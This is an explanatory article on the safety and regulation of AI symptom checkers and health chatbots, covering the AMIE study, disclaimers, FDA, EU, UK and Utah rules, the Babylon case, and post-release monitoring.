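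A second doctor watched every conversation live, with instructions to interrupt if anyone was at risk of harm, AMIE upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 patients' conversations needed interrupting, which is compatible with a true interruption rate of up to 3%. This result is also weak evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

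After each conversation, the supervisors talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version later published in *The Lancet*, reports that they corrected or added to as many as six of the 98 conversations. Those six are a better guide to what would happen without a supervisor than the figure of zero.

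AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Blinded raters found its diagnoses about as good as those of the clinic's doctors, though the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cheaper. But the doctors had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so it may have influenced both their diagnoses and the ones in the chart. Google is now running a nationwide randomised study with the care provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

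The handover from questionnaire to doctor can fail in two ways. The doctor may not read the report, as happened with 40% of the Ada reports in the Berlin trial, or the person may not be able to get an appointment. Much of the improvement in ESSENCE came after people saw links for booking an appointment, and a tool can't offer these where no appointments are available.

### What a disclaimer does

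The easiest safeguard to add is a line such as "This is not a medical diagnosis." Good evidence that such disclaimers change what people do is hard to find. AMIE's suggestions in Boston carried clear disclaimers, but every patient also had an appointment, so it's unclear from the study whether the disclaimers had any effect. The closest evidence comes from dietary supplements. US law requires their labels to state that the FDA hasn't evaluated the maker's claims. In a 2015 review in *Health Affairs*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that these disclaimers don't reliably convey their intended message.

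Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. This drop may matter less than it seems, because someone who reads "not a diagnosis" above a list of diagnoses ranked by probability will probably believe the list anyway. An instruction such as "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm" is more useful because the reader can act on it.

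### Why the maker's description decides the rules

A disclaimer can matter more to a regulator than to a patient, because software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, regardless of what the code can do. Under EU law, regulators look for that intention in the label, the instructions and the promotional material. In the United States, even sales demonstrations count as evidence of intention, according to the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026).

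Two companies could therefore sell the same program under different rules. A company that advertises the program as finding the cause of your symptoms has made a medical device, while one that calls it a general assistant that can explain health topics probably hasn't. OpenAI presented ChatGPT Health as a support for medical care that isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet in a Pew survey, a quarter of US adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. The regulators' test was designed for products with one purpose, but people can use a chatbot for many purposes.

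### The United States

Most American symptom checkers are probably medical devices for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules, because it considers the risk low. The FDA's list of such software includes programs that turn a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions with advice on when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend the right type of health care facility. Canvas Dx, which helps to diagnose one named condition, had to go through FDA review.

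In January 2026 the FDA revised a separate guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Such software isn't a device if it meets four criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
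4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation.

A tool for the public fails the third criterion. The main change is that the FDA will now tolerate software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, where it previously expected a list of options. Nothing changed for symptom checkers and health chatbots, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that existing policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers. The FDA also planned to revise the policy behind its low-risk list during the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, so developers should check the current wording before relying on it.

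In August 2026 the agency published a third document, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which could eventually matter more. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper would rate risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output are. By that standard, a program that tells a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital looks risky, although the current list treats advice on where to seek care as low-risk. The paper leaves open which chatbots are devices. It isn't even draft guidance, and it has drawn more than 500 comments with competing views (RAPS, *GenAI*). Provider groups, for example, want developers rather than doctors to be accountable for safety and performance (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should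 be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

For now, no device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way, as MedTech Dive reports.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is stricter on paper. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, the class rises to IIb or III. Some older tools that their makers self-certified under the previous rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028, if the makers applied for the new assessment in time.

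The AI Act's requirements take effect in stages. Bans on certain uses began in February 2025, and rules for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be able to tell when they are talking to a machine. AI in a medical device that needs independent assessment counts as high-risk. The Act originally gave makers of such AI until August 2027 to comply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to August 2028, so companies should check the text in force before planning around either date.

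The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under the *Symptom checkers* appendix to its guidance, whether a symptom checker counts as a medical device depends on its output.

| What the software gives the user | Status under the UK guidance |
|---|---|
| Reference information about conditions | Unlikely to be a device |
| Every matching condition, in alphabetical order | Unlikely to be a device |
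| Only advice on where to go, such as a family doctor or A&E | Unlikely to be a device |
| Some of the matching conditions, or their likelihood | May be a device, normally class I |
| A diagnosis, or a claim to do a clinician's diagnostic work | Class IIa |

For lay users, an "indicative" diagnosis may be enough to put a tool in class IIa, so calling the diagnosis provisional doesn't necessarily keep the tool out of that class. The third row is odd from a safety point of view because a tool that only advises people on how soon to seek care is the most likely to fall outside the rules, yet the most dangerous mistake self-diagnosis tools make is telling a person with a heart attack to wait for an appointment.

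### Utah's draft on what counts as review

American states are filling some of the gaps. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026. Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act. In its pilot with the company Doctronic, AI helps to renew prescriptions, and a practitioner still authorises each request. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, but in October Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

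On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office published a draft bill for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the bill's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to. A directive system acts before a provider decides, under an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The bill would allow directive and autonomous systems to operate only under a temporary, audited agreement with the state.

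Meaningful review means that a provider assesses this output for this person before it reaches them, with the power to change or reject it. The draft excludes five substitutes:

- checking a sample of outputs
- checking after the patient has the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many cases, too little time or too little information

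AMIE would probably pass if a doctor with enough time approved each message. The Boston study probably wouldn't, even with a doctor watching every conversation, because AMIE gave patients its suggestions directly unless the supervisor stepped in. A home symptom checker that names a likely disease looks like an autonomous system. It is less clear how the definitions would treat a general chatbot whose maker says it doesn't diagnose.

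Under the draft, a clinician who relies on a wrong output would be presumed to have acted properly unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Whoever controls a system that acts before review, including the developer, could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would. Tanatarova notes that the draft would also require providers to tell patients when using certain AI systems.

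Liability can distort clinical review. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did, but the figure fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Doctors who know they may be blamed more for disagreeing with an AI have a reason to agree with it, which defeats the purpose of having a doctor check its conclusions. In a second experiment, 53% of people blamed the radiologist if he had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 75% if he had read it only afterwards. A review screen could likewise show the patient's answers before the tool's conclusion.

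### The Babylon case

Babylon, a British company, offered a symptom checker alongside video appointments with NHS doctors. In 2018 it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for new family doctors, above the average pass mark of 72%. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied in *The Lancet* that the company's study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. Babylon's symptom checker was a class I device, the lowest class, which manufacturers can self-certify. Under the MHRA guidance, claiming to match clinicians can move a tool into class IIa.

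David Watkins, a consultant oncologist, had been typing cases into Babylon's chatbot since 2017 and posting the worst answers online. In one, the chatbot told a woman with symptoms of a heart attack that she might be having a panic attack, but warned a man of the same age with the same symptoms about his heart. In February 2020 Babylon publicly called Watkins a troll. It said that fewer than 100 of his roughly 2,400 tests had raised concerns, and that its doctors had found errors in 20, which it had fixed.

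Neither side's numbers give an error rate for patients, because Watkins chose cases to expose faults. But the company had missed 20 real errors, which is serious for a safety system. In December 2020, according to TechCrunch, the MHRA wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them. By then he had been reporting problems for more than three years. Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons, not because of regulatory action.

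### Monitoring after release

After release, developers need to look for errors themselves rather than wait for an outside clinician to find them. The basic measure is how many people needed emergency care within a few days of the tool telling them to stay at home or wait. This requires linking each result to later hospital records. For people with no hospital record, it requires a follow-up message and a check of the register of deaths.

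If a developer can link only some users to their hospital records, the miss rate it reports can be too low. Suppose a tool gives 50,000 people a year non-urgent advice, and 50 of them are having an emergency. If the developer can see only the records of one hospital group that treats 40% of the area's emergencies, it will find about 20 of them and report a miss rate of 0.4 per 1,000 instead of 1. Developers should publish the share of users they could trace beside every miss rate.

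Reports from users and clinicians provide information missing from the records, especially the exact wording that misled someone. In the EU, device makers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, and sooner after a death. Great Britain tightened its reporting rules in June 2025. An American company whose tool is on the FDA's low-risk list can expect the agency not to enforce such reporting rules, and device reporting rules don't apply to a general chatbot that isn't a device.

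A tool needs to be tested again when it changes, since even small changes can affect its behavior. In the CLIMB test, for example, adding a question counter made the models keep asking questions for longer. The discussion paper makes the maker responsible for evaluating a finished device, even when another company supplies the language model, and includes a question about how makers can detect updates to that model. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into such models among the risks.

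Adaptive tools are difficult to retest when their question policy changes. A team can run a new diagnosis model on last year's conversations, but it can't test a new question policy that way, because last year's patients never answered the new questions. The new policy has to be tested on simulated patients with full histories, then in a limited release to real ones. A tool can also become less accurate when nothing in it has changed, for instance when a flu season makes its stored probabilities wrong.

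The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad trade-off for a home-use tool unless the developer can trace the users the tool told to stay home.

### Questions for a buyer or reviewer

From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified US health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic. Buyers who want this information will have to ask for it.

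1. Who sees a result before the patient does, and how many do they review in an hour? A reviewer with 30 seconds per case is approving, not reviewing.
2. Who checks the results that the tool calls mild? If nobody does, missed emergencies stay hidden.
3. Does the advertising match the registered intended use? A mismatch may mean that a tool sold as a doctor's equal has had only the checks meant for a leaflet.
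4. What share of the people told to stay at home can the supplier trace, including those who went to another hospital? A low share makes any miss rate look better than it is.
5. What happened to the last ten complaints from outside clinicians? Babylon's critic had to wait years for an official answer.
6. Which version did the safety study test, and would the supplier know if the underlying model changed tomorrow? Otherwise the evidence may describe a product that no longer exists.
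7. Where does a person go when the advice is "see a doctor today" and no appointment is free? Without an answer, correct advice can still end in a missed emergency.
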